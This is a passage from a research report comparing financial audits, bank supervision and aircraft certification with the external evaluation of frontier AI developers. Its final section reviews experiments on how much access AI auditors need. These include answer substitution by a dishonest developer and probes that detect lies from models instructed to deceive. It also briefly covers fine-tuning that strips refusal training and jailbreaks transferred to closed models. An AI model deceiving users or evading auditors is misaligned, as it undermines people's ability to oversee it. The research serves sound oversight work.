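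The true chance of detection could also be higher than a third. A new auditor who wants to avoid blame may insist on correcting borderline accounting choices that the old auditor had accepted in good faith, so some of the extra restatements may reflect caution rather than hidden misconduct. The estimate for frauds exposed by auditors avoids some of this problem, but it rests on only seven cases among Andersen's former clients.

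Even with these doubts, the result bears directly on whether large companies are too big to monitor. Andersen's clients were as large and complex after December 2001 as before, and their records were the same, but people who badly wanted to find problems found about three times as many as usual. In normal times, a lack of effort and suspicion seems to have limited what people found more than the size of the task did.

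Small companies, those with less than $750 million in assets, do not look much easier to monitor either. For restatements, the estimated chance of detection was 0.42 at small companies and 0.34 at large ones. For shareholder lawsuits, it was 0.29 at small companies and 0.47 at large ones, probably because lawyers gain less by suing a company with little money.

### What happens when a company loses an analyst

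Jensen and Meckling argued that analysts restrain managers. If so, companies followed by more analysts should have more honest accounts. In *Analyst Coverage and Earnings Management* (2008), Yu found that these companies did less earnings management, which means using accounting discretion to make profits look better or steadier than they are. But this may be because analysts prefer to follow companies with honest accounts.

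Yu tried to address this by using changes in coverage that occurred because brokerage firms grew or shrank, or because a company joined the S&P 500 share index. The results held. Joining the index is an imperfect test, though, because it also brings new shareholders, who may restrain managers themselves.

In *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure* (2013), Irani and Oesch used brokerage mergers as a cleaner source of change in analyst coverage. When two brokerage firms merge, both may employ an analyst who covers the same company. The merged firm needs only one, so the company often loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own accounts. The researchers could then compare it with similar companies that had not lost one.

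For example, if a measure of accounting manipulation rises from 10 to 13 at companies that lost an analyst and from 10 to 11 at the others, the estimated effect of losing the analyst is the additional rise of 2. A recession or a new accounting rule could explain the rise of 1 that both groups share. This estimate assumes that the measure would have risen equally in both groups if neither had lost an analyst, which researchers can partly check by comparing the groups' trends before the merger.

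Irani and Oesch found that financial reporting got worse after companies lost an analyst, especially where shareholders had weak rights. Chen, Harford and Lin, in *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?* (2015), added cases in which a brokerage firm closed. After losing an analyst, companies managed their earnings more, overpaid their chief executives by more and were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value. Investors also valued these companies' cash less, as if they expected managers to waste it.

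Most of these effects came from companies that had few analysts to begin with and faced little competition. A company that drops from four analysts to three loses a quarter of its coverage, while one that drops from 30 to 29 loses about 3%. Large companies usually have many analysts, so one more probably adds less. But studies of the mergers measure only the effect of losing one analyst, not how a large company would behave if it had none.

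Some analysts also seem to be better monitors than others. Yu found stronger effects for experienced analysts and those at top brokerage firms. In the fraud sample of 1996 to 2004, Dyck and colleagues could trace the careers of 20 analysts who exposed a fraud. Half of them were on a well-known list of "all-star" analysts, compared with about 10 per cent of the other analysts who covered the same companies.

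In a later study, *Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management* (2016), Irani and Oesch separated accounting manipulation from real changes made to reach a profit target, such as cutting research spending. When companies lost an analyst, accounting manipulation rose but the real changes became less common. Analysts had apparently been pushing managers away from accounting manipulation and towards real changes, much as Holmström and Milgrom's theory of multiple tasks would predict. A study that measured only accounting manipulation would have overstated how much analysts benefited the company.

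### Size and complexity pull in opposite directions

Studies that measure only a company's size cannot separate size from complexity, because large companies are often complex as well. A water company with a million customers and one network may be large but fairly simple, while a much smaller firm with subsidiaries in 12 countries, three recent acquisitions and a product that changes every few months may be far harder to check.

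*Determinants of Weaknesses in Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) separated company size from complexity in a study of 779 companies that disclosed material weaknesses in their internal controls between August 2002 and 2005. Internal controls are the routines a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. A weakness is "material" if it leaves a real chance that a significant error will get through.

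The companies with weaknesses tended to be smaller, younger and financially weaker than others. They were also more likely to be complex, growing rapidly or reorganising. A plausible reason is that larger companies can afford specialist staff and better systems, while each new line of business or foreign subsidiary adds places where something can go wrong.

Companies with serious, company-wide weaknesses were typically small and young, with little money. Those with weaknesses only in particular accounts were usually in good financial health, but had complex, varied and fast-changing operations.

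Opposite effects like these can cancel out. If doubling a company's size cut the number of weaknesses by a fifth, and the added complexity raised it by a quarter, the number would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A researcher who looked only at size would wrongly conclude that neither size nor complexity mattered.

The definition of a material weakness also somewhat favours large companies. A possible error of $5 million is serious at a company that earns $20 million a year but trivial at one that earns $20 billion. A large company can therefore have many more small faults than a small one and still report fewer material weaknesses.

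Size also affects how much fraud people notice. Dyck and colleagues used a score that predicts manipulation from patterns in a company's accounts. Among large companies in 1998 to 2000, the score fell as assets rose, which suggests less manipulation at the bigger ones. A different score showed no clear relationship with assets. Yet the bigger companies were more likely to have a fraud exposed by auditors or the SEC. Perhaps they cheated in ways the scores could not detect. Or they may have attracted more scrutiny, in which case counting known frauds makes large companies look worse than they are.

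### Better auditors or better clients

Most very large companies hire one of the "Big Four" audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Clients of these firms tend to have better-looking accounts than clients of smaller firms. That could mean the Big Four are better auditors, as DeAngelo's argument about size implies, or that they have better clients.

Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang tested whether Big Four auditors do better audits in *Can Big 4 versus Non-Big 4 Differences in Audit-Quality Proxies Be Attributed to Client Characteristics?* (2011). They used each company's size and other features to estimate how likely it was to hire a Big Four auditor, then paired Big Four clients with similar companies that used other auditors. The Big Four's advantage disappeared on three common measures, including how accurately analysts could forecast the company's profits. Most of the advantage had come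 from differences between the clients, mainly in size.

DeFond, Erkens and Zhang replied in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?* (2017) that this kind of matching is sensitive to the researcher's choices. They tried thousands of combinations of those choices, and most still favoured the large auditors. Neither study provides much evidence about the very largest companies, because almost none of them use a smaller auditor, which leaves nothing to match them with.

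The Andersen episode shows how auditors' choice of clients can distort comparisons of their warnings. Krishnan and colleagues (2007), whose results Dyck and colleagues report, looked at how often Big Four auditors warned that a client might not survive. Among large companies, the auditors warned about 5.6 per cent of former Andersen clients and 2.3 per cent of others. Among small companies, they warned about 6.2 per cent of former Andersen clients and 14.5 per cent of others. The auditors seem to have accepted nearly all of Andersen's large clients but only the healthiest small ones. This selection, rather than greater leniency, probably explains the lower warning rate among Andersen's former small clients.

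### What inspectors find in audits

Inspections give more direct evidence of audit quality than the client's results do, because inspectors can read the auditor's working papers. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) carries out these inspections. Its most widely used figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

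| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the figures up to 2024. For 2025, Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) gives deficiency rates of 5 per cent each for Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, 20 of the 256 were deficient. The rates were much higher at the next two firms by size, at 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton.

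The gap between the Big Four and the next two firms is some evidence that the largest auditors do better work, since the inspectors judge the audit and not the client. It isn't conclusive, because orderly client records also make it easier for an auditor to gather enough evidence.

In 2022 and 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that some of the best-resourced auditors in the world had signed without enough evidence in about a quarter of the audits examined. Among all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46 per cent of audits in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these rates do not describe a typical audit. The PCAOB also notes in its reports that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong.

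*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the sharp fall in 2025 was too large to be luck. It puts the odds of such a drop occurring by chance at one in 14,000 and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. Meanwhile, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget. The post suggests that the board may have removed findings after the audit firms objected, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps that process confidential.

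Enforcement weakened over the same period. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Canada, which has a different audit regulator, saw no change as dramatic. The Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB, 2026) found significant problems in 23 per cent of audit files in 2025, compared with 24 per cent in 2024 and 34 per cent in 2023. These figures also cover smaller audit firms, so the comparison is rough.

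However, PCAOB inspectors still found faults in about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, and in 66 per cent of the brokerage-firm audits covered in Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* that the PCAOB's staff also saw improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. But this is the regulator's own judgement, so it does little to answer the suspicion.

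The Big Four's I.A rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, then fell by more than two thirds by 2025. Firms this large probably do not change how they work that quickly, so the rates likely reflect some change in the inspectors as well as in the audits. Outsiders cannot separate the two, so a short list of findings is as hard to interpret as a clean audit report.

### What carries over to AI developers

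The Andersen result is probably the most useful for AI. Routine scrutiny found about a third of the misconduct that determined searchers would have found in similar companies. Outsiders may likewise find many more problems at a developer with few known ones after a serious incident gives them a reason to search. The one-third figure itself does not apply to AI developers, since it describes accounting misconduct in one country around 2001.

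Frontier AI developers tend to be young, grow very fast and change their products constantly, and Doyle, Ge and McVay found that all three traits are associated with weak internal controls. The developers' money would tend to strengthen controls, because it can pay for good systems and staff. An auditor should therefore worry less about a developer's size than about how quickly its models, teams and procedures change between visits.

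The analyst studies imply that an additional monitor helps most where there are few already. Few outsiders see a developer's internal records, so by analogy, giving one more outsider access to them should improve monitoring more than adding another tester of the public product. However, no one has tested this with a natural experiment like a broker merger, and an analyst's work differs a good deal from an AI evaluator's.

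Financial auditing also has detailed standards that AI auditing mostly lacks. Accounting standards specify how a company must record a sale, so two competent auditors can usually agree that an entry is wrong. No comparable rule specifies how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a model to give, or how thoroughly a company must test whether its model gives such help. Without such a rule, researchers cannot count the AI equivalent of restatements, which they would need to repeat the Andersen calculation for AI.

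Because companies produce accounts regularly, auditors may also find an error that they missed in the previous audit. An AI developer, however, may have replaced a model before anyone could repeat last year's test on it.

Legal duties also seem to matter. In October 2002, American standard-setters gave auditors more explicit responsibility for detecting fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent between the earlier and later parts of their sample. The new standard does not explain the whole increase, because Andersen's collapse had just frightened every American audit firm. But under either explanation, auditors found more fraud once missing it could ruin them. Most AI evaluators work under voluntary agreements and sign no opinion that investors could sue over.

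Financial auditors judge whether an error is material relative to the size of the company, so a $5 million error matters less as a company grows. This is one reason large companies can look well controlled. Materiality fits AI badly because a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus is just as dangerous whether its developer earns $20 million or $20 billion. If AI auditors also judged faults relative to company size, they would be most lenient towards the developers with the most capable models.

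## Studies of examiners and raters at opaque institutions

Inspecting a bank, like inspecting an AI developer, takes much more judgement than auditing an ordinary company, where financial auditors can check most entries against a rule and a receipt. A bank's main assets are loans, whose worth depends on whether thousands of borrowers will repay, and the bank's own lending officers can judge that better than an outsider can. Decades of data on banks are available, because rating agencies grade them from outside while government examiners work inside them.

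### How often raters disagree

If a company is hard to judge, competent outsiders should disagree about it more often. Morgan's *Rating Banks* (2000), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2002, used this idea to measure opacity. Moody's and S&P grade bonds on matching scales by how likely the borrower is to repay. Morgan collected their first ratings of 7,862 bonds that American companies issued between January 1983 and July 1993, and counted a bond's rating as "split" if the two agencies differed by at least one grade.

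| Issuer | Bonds | Split ratings | Average gap, in grades | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 848 | 62.9% | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| All non-banks | 7,014 | 50.0% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Insurers | 150 | 81.3% | 1.33 | 0.09 |
| Mining | 107 | 71.0% | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 511 | 63.6% | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Public utilities | 1,884 | 50.1% | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Other finance and real estate | 1,941 | 34.8% | 0.46 | 0.57 |

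The agencies agreed on 37.1 per cent of bank bonds, but they would have agreed on 10.6 per cent if each had assigned its usual mix of grades at random. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (37.1 − 10.6) / (100 − 10.6), or about 0.30.

Morgan's results suggest that banks are unusually opaque. After allowing for a bond's average rating, maturity, size and year of issue, he found that a split rating was about 18 percentage points more likely for a bank's bond than for a non-bank's. Before these adjustments, mining and trading companies had more split ratings than banks, but their bonds were much riskier, and the agencies disagree more about risky bonds. Even after the adjustments, insurers were harder to rate than banks, and mining companies were about as hard, perhaps because outsiders find it difficult to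 value oil and gas that is still underground.

To find out why the rating agencies disagreed, Morgan matched 532 of the bonds to the balance sheets of the 96 banking groups that issued them. The agencies disagreed more when a bank held more loans or more trading assets, and less when it had more capital to absorb losses. Loans raised disagreement only at banks with below-average capital. Trading assets, unlike loans, are usually easy to price, but a trader can replace them within minutes, so an accurate inspection soon goes out of date. Disagreement fell as banks got larger, then rose again.

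Later work supports the general pattern. Gu's doctoral dissertation (2011) studied bonds issued from 1991 to 2010 and also found that banks were more opaque than other companies. *Asset Opaqueness and Split Bond Ratings* (2007) studied companies outside banking and found that split ratings were more likely when assets were more opaque, by six of seven measures.

Some of the disagreement about banks may have been over whether the government would protect their investors. Until 1986, investors could expect it to rescue the largest banks and their parent companies, and bank bonds had split ratings about as often as other bonds. Splits became much more common once regulators found a way to save a bank without protecting its parent company's investors. Raters may have differed over whether the government would keep to this policy, but that would not explain why disagreement also depended on the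 bank's assets.

Disagreement also shows only that raters are uncertain, since two raters can agree and both be wrong. The sector with the fewest splits, "other finance and real estate", consisted mostly of bonds backed by a fixed pool of assets, which Morgan described as very safe and very certain to outsiders. Less than ten years after his paper, bonds backed by pools of American home loans, many of which had carried the highest rating, were at the centre of a financial crisis.

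### The same grade for large and small issuers

He, Qian and Strahan studied those mortgage securities in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012). The issuer of a mortgage security pools thousands of home loans and sells the right to the repayments in slices, some of which get paid before others. Few investors could check the loans themselves, so they relied on the rating. If a top rating meant the same thing for every issuer, similar slices with that rating should have paid similar interest and held their value about equally well.

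During the boom of 2004 to 2006, slices of loan pools sold by large issuers paid more interest at the outset than similar slices from small issuers, and their prices later fell further. He, Qian and Strahan concluded that rating agencies had rated large issuers more generously, and that investors had partly allowed for this. The agencies had a motive to favour large issuers, since issuers paid them and large issuers brought the most business. But the same price pattern could have arisen without favouritism if large issuers had put worse loans into their pools in ways that the agencies' methods failed to detect.

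This differs from the finding that audit offices were, if anything, more willing to warn about their larger clients. An auditor who fails to warn that a company is failing may be sued, while American courts have often treated ratings as opinions, which makes raters harder to hold liable. Monitors may therefore be more lenient with large clients when the product is hard to judge and they face little penalty for mistakes.

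### How much examiners' time a large bank needs

Rating agencies rely heavily on what a company chooses to show them, but bank examiners can read internal reports, question managers and inspect individual loans. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own American banks, and its examiners record the hours they spend on each company.

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) analysed these records for about 770 companies with at least $1 billion in assets, from 1998 to 2014. It found that hours rose roughly in proportion to a bank's size, but the result depends on the method. When the analysis puts banks above $10 billion in a separate category, the estimate falls to about 0.8 per cent more hours for each extra 1 per cent of assets. The same researchers' earlier paper, *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), also reported that hours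 rose less than proportionally.

Supervisory hours could rise with a bank's size because large banks are harder to supervise or because supervisors worry about them more. Eisenbach and colleagues built a model to separate these reasons, and estimate that a bank 10 per cent larger needs only about 6 per cent more hours to reach the same probability of distress. A bank twice as large therefore needs about one and a half times the hours (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5). Supervisors devote more hours than this to large banks because they are more concerned about them failing. Jensen and Meckling's expectation that larger organisations cost more to monitor holds here for the total cost, but not for the cost per dollar of assets. Part of the saving may arise because large banks spread their risks more widely, rather than because examiners find them easier to understand.

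Supervisors also spend more time on troubled banks. A bank rated 3, a middling rating, got nearly four times the hours of an equally large bank rated 1, the best rating. A simple comparison could therefore make supervision look harmful, because the banks that get more of it tend to be in worse shape already.

To get around this, the researchers looked for factors that affect how much attention a bank gets but have nothing to do with its health. They used how busy the local examiners were with other banks, a rule that lets small, sound banks go two years between examinations, and whether the bank was among the largest in its district. They estimate that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 per cent. At the riskiest banks the reduction was 8 points. "Severe stress" includes getting a very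 poor rating from the Federal Reserve, so the estimate could partly reflect examiners' judgments of banks they had supervised themselves. But the effects on bank failures and very low profits were similarly large.

When supervisors spend more time on one bank, they also have less for the others. Supervisory staff grew by about half after the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis, but so much effort moved to large banks that hours at banks below $10 billion fell by more than 20 per cent for a given size and rating. According to the model, this shift raised risk at small banks by more than it lowered risk at large ones, though the failure of a large bank can do much more harm. The model also implies that distress during and just after the crisis would have been about 10 per cent lower if the 2014 staff had been in place in 2007.

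### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

The boundaries of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts date from a 1913 law and have not changed as the banking industry has moved. At the end of 2014, the largest bank holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion in assets would be a leading bank in St Louis but unremarkable in New York.

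Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser used this accident of geography in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2016; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020). They found that the five largest banks in a district, and any others close in size to the fifth, received more than twice the hours of supervision that their size, complexity and condition would predict. They then compared each of these banks with similar ones that were not near the top of their own districts.

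The more closely supervised banks' share of bad loans was 15 to 25 per cent lower than their counterparts', and their earnings were steadier. The gap in risk widened during downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. The extra safety seems to have cost the banks little, since they were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

A bank that dominates its district may be cautious for reasons other than supervision, such as not wanting to lose loyal depositors. Hirtle and colleagues' results held when they matched banks on market share and several other features, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out such reasons. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Eisenbach and colleagues used the same measure, local rank, as one of their three sources of variation. Their other two sources gave consistent results, though, which makes it more likely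 that supervision itself did some good.

The comparison excludes the largest banks because there are no similar banks to pair them with. Research on the Big Four audit firms has the same gap. The best evidence that examiners reduce risk therefore comes from medium-sized and fairly large banks, and it doesn't establish how well examiners do at the largest ones.

The design also cannot show which of the examiners' actions helped. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may give a bank's own risk managers more influence over colleagues who want to lend more. An evaluator inside an AI company might similarly give its safety staff more influence, even without finding anything they had missed.

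### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after a run by its depositors, although examiners had been visiting it for years. Federal Reserve staff who had taken no part in supervising the bank reviewed the failure (Federal Reserve, 2023). They blamed the bank's board and managers first, but also concluded that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough.

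Supervisors failed to see the problem with the bank's liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it) before the bank failed in a run. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review, supervisors rated liquidity as strong and gave it only limited checks under guidelines for smaller firms, although the bank was growing fast and had an unusual business.

Supervisors saw many other problems. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 formal findings to the bank and its parent since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. The bank had also been without a chief risk officer since April 2022. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*, supervisors chose not to cite the bank for a violation, because it was looking to fill the post.

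The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* gives several reasons for the slow response, including limited resources and delays in applying stricter standards to a fast-growing bank. Supervisors also tended to seek consensus and keep gathering evidence while the bank deteriorated. Careful people understandably want more evidence, but waiting for it gives a fast-growing company more time to get into trouble.

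A witness disputed this account in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023). He argued that supervisors had been "plenty assertive" about compliance processes, but not about the risks that caused the bank to fail. If he was right, more forceful supervisors might only have made the bank fix the wrong things sooner. The 31 open findings are compatible with both accounts. The liquidity rating supports the witness's account, while the leniency over the missing risk officer supports the Federal Reserve's. Misdirected attention and leniency probably both contributed to the bank's failure.

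Examiners had been slow to act before. The Federal Reserve also cites a 2011 review of 35 banks that had failed since 2009, in which its inspector general concluded that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted on them in time. The review covered only failed banks, not those saved by an examiner's warning, so it cannot show how often examiners are too slow. But it does show that even an examiner with full access and the power to give orders may let a problem continue.

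### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had approved the design.

American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf while the company still pays them. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA's role in approving the aircraft shrank as the work went on, although Stein and colleagues describe aviation as a field in which public bodies play a large part in audits.

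Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, and limited it to moving the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Important FAA staff did not learn of this or did not understand what it meant. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the change. The group then left MCAS out of its report on the training pilots would need.

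Boeing also had a warning from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some of the Boeing employees the FAA had authorised to represent it knew about this result, and it found no evidence that they had told the agency.

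The official inquiries disagreed about whether delegation was to blame. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the system was sound and should continue. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found in 2019 that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete function, and that the FAA did not know enough about it to assess it properly. In September 2020 the House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its managers' lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The two critical reports are more persuasive because they identify specific facts that Boeing knew and the FAA did not. Congress tightened the rules on delegation and disclosure that December.

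The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018, it estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

Silicon Valley Bank changed mainly by growing, which examiners could see in its accounts. The change to Boeing's MCAS flight-control software was a few lines in a technical specification, and inspectors who understood the earlier version had no reason to look again unless someone told them. AI developers often change their models and safeguards, so an evaluator who has approved one version likewise depends on being told about the next.

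### Embedded evaluators and resident bank examiners

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks all year. Its arrangement with METR gives a team of six close to the access an employee has. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in October 2026 that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped that such access would become standard.

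Six people may be too few for the job, but six isn't a small number compared with the examiners at most banks. In the data that Eisenbach and colleagues used, the average bank received about 1,500 hours of Federal Reserve supervision a year, and banks above $10 billion received about 4,500. A full-time examiner works about 1,900 hours a year, so even those larger banks received the work of only two or three people. Six full-time evaluators would supply about 11,400 hours. These figures leave out the other agencies that examine the same banks, and the very largest banks get far more supervision than the average.

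Krell's point about procedure seems stronger. Bank examiners arrive knowing what to ask for, while METR's team has to design its own tests as it reads. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He also wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. That makes more sense than tying it to company size, because a small developer can train a dangerous model.

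Examiners also have better standards. Every large bank reports its capital and bad loans each quarter in the same format, so an examiner can compare one bank with dozens of others. An evaluator at an AI developer mostly has to judge whether the company's own argument is sound. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk. The criticism was useful, but METR had no agreed threshold for judging the report.

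Bank examiners and AI evaluators differ most in legal power. As Hirtle and colleagues explain, an examiner who finds a weakness can issue a confidential order that usually sets a timetable for fixing it. The bank then writes a plan, which supervisors must approve, and they track its progress. If the bank is slow to act, they can make the matter public, fine the bank, restrict its growth or stop it from paying dividends. An evaluator who works at an AI company by agreement can do none of this. The evaluator can ask for a document, but the company decides whether to provide it, and no evaluator can hold back a release.

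One advantage evaluators have over bank examiners is that they can sometimes speak publicly. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's report, whereas the Federal Reserve keeps its ratings and most of its findings secret. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank could not see the 31 open findings until after the bank had failed. But publicity works only if customers, investors or governments respond to it, and evaluators can publish only what their agreements with developers allow.

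The evidence that bank supervision lowers risk comes from examiners who had both deep access and the power to give orders. Neither study can show how much safer the banks would have been if examiners could only look and advise. The evidence therefore supports embedded evaluation less than the comparison implies, but it is still a good reason to think that people with inside access can find problems worth fixing. Evaluators would be closer to an examiner's position if a law required developers to give them the records they request and to fix the serious problems evaluators find by a deadline.

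## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

AI evaluators have to negotiate with developers for access, and both sides would bargain better if they knew how much each kind of access helps an audit. Researchers have recently begun to measure this by planting a problem in a model, giving auditors different kinds of access and counting how often they find it.

### The case against black-box audits

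These experiments test the claim in the title of a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send queries, read the answers and consult the developer's summary documents. Google had defended this approach in 2021 while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

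Casper and colleagues argued that a model can receive so many inputs that a tester has to guess which ones matter, and will probably miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use those calculations to search for prompts that make the model fail. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of the time, by developing the attacks on an openly available model and then trying them on the closed ones.

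Full white-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo most of that training and reveal abilities the model seemed to lack. An auditor who can only send queries may miss those abilities.

Internal access can even help show that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Queries can turn up examples of pandering, but finding none proves little. It would be much better evidence if nothing in the model's activations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, because the model would then have no means of pandering to them. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, code and the results of internal tests, which help auditors decide where to look for problems and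 trace them to the decisions that caused them.

These arguments show that inside access permits techniques a black-box auditor cannot use, but not how many more problems an auditor would find with it, because Casper and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not compare auditors with different access. Cen and Alur (2024) took a milder position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, calling black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when an auditor needs more. They wrote that black-box access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and reveals how the system would really behave. It reveals real behavior only if the developer passes on the model's true answers and the model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere.

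### Trading access for queries or computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor who lacks one resource can make up for it with another. They replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task using examples with known answers, such as replies marked as honest or as lies. The probe then judges new cases.

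The researchers varied how many queries the probe could use, how many adjustable parameters it had (their measure of computing capacity) and how much information it received from the model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer, and at the next level it also received a measure of the model's confidence in that answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting near the output and working back towards the input. The researchers trained 64 probes for each combination of resources and recorded how well they did.

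They then drew level curves, which are like the contour lines on a map, with each curve joining all the combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. Suppose an auditor does equally well with full access and 100 queries, or with final answers only and 1,000 queries. Both combinations are on the same curve, so a developer that wants to protect its model's internals could offer 900 more queries instead of full access. If the curve never reaches the final-answers level, no number of queries in the range tested can replace inside access.

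The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the difference in loan approval rates between men and women. The researchers built 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. On a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

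This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs. If an auditor sent 50 queries for each group and approval rates were around one half, the estimated gap would have a standard error of about 0.10. Sending 200 queries for each group would halve that error without requiring access to the model's internals.

**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to one query as its answer to another. A lender could hide a loan rejection this way by reporting the approval its model gave to a very similar applicant. The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it rates a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

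Probes that received only final answers scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries, because a bare "yes" doesn't show which applicant it belongs to. On average, adding the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of the query that later layers lose. Together, these gains brought the average score to about 0.69, which is still weak, but that average includes audits that used a single query per model and did little better than guessing. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

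The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a variant of the experiment, the developer picked the most similar query with the opposite answer and did not try to match the model's confidence. An auditor could then detect nearly every substitution from confidence alone. These results assume that the developer hands over the model's real internal calculations for the query it substituted. A developer that also faked those calculations would be harder to catch, but it would have to fake far more.

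**Lies.** In the third task, the probe had to pick out lies told by four real language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Each model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user, and then judged whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The table gives average scores across the four models for the largest probe.

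| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

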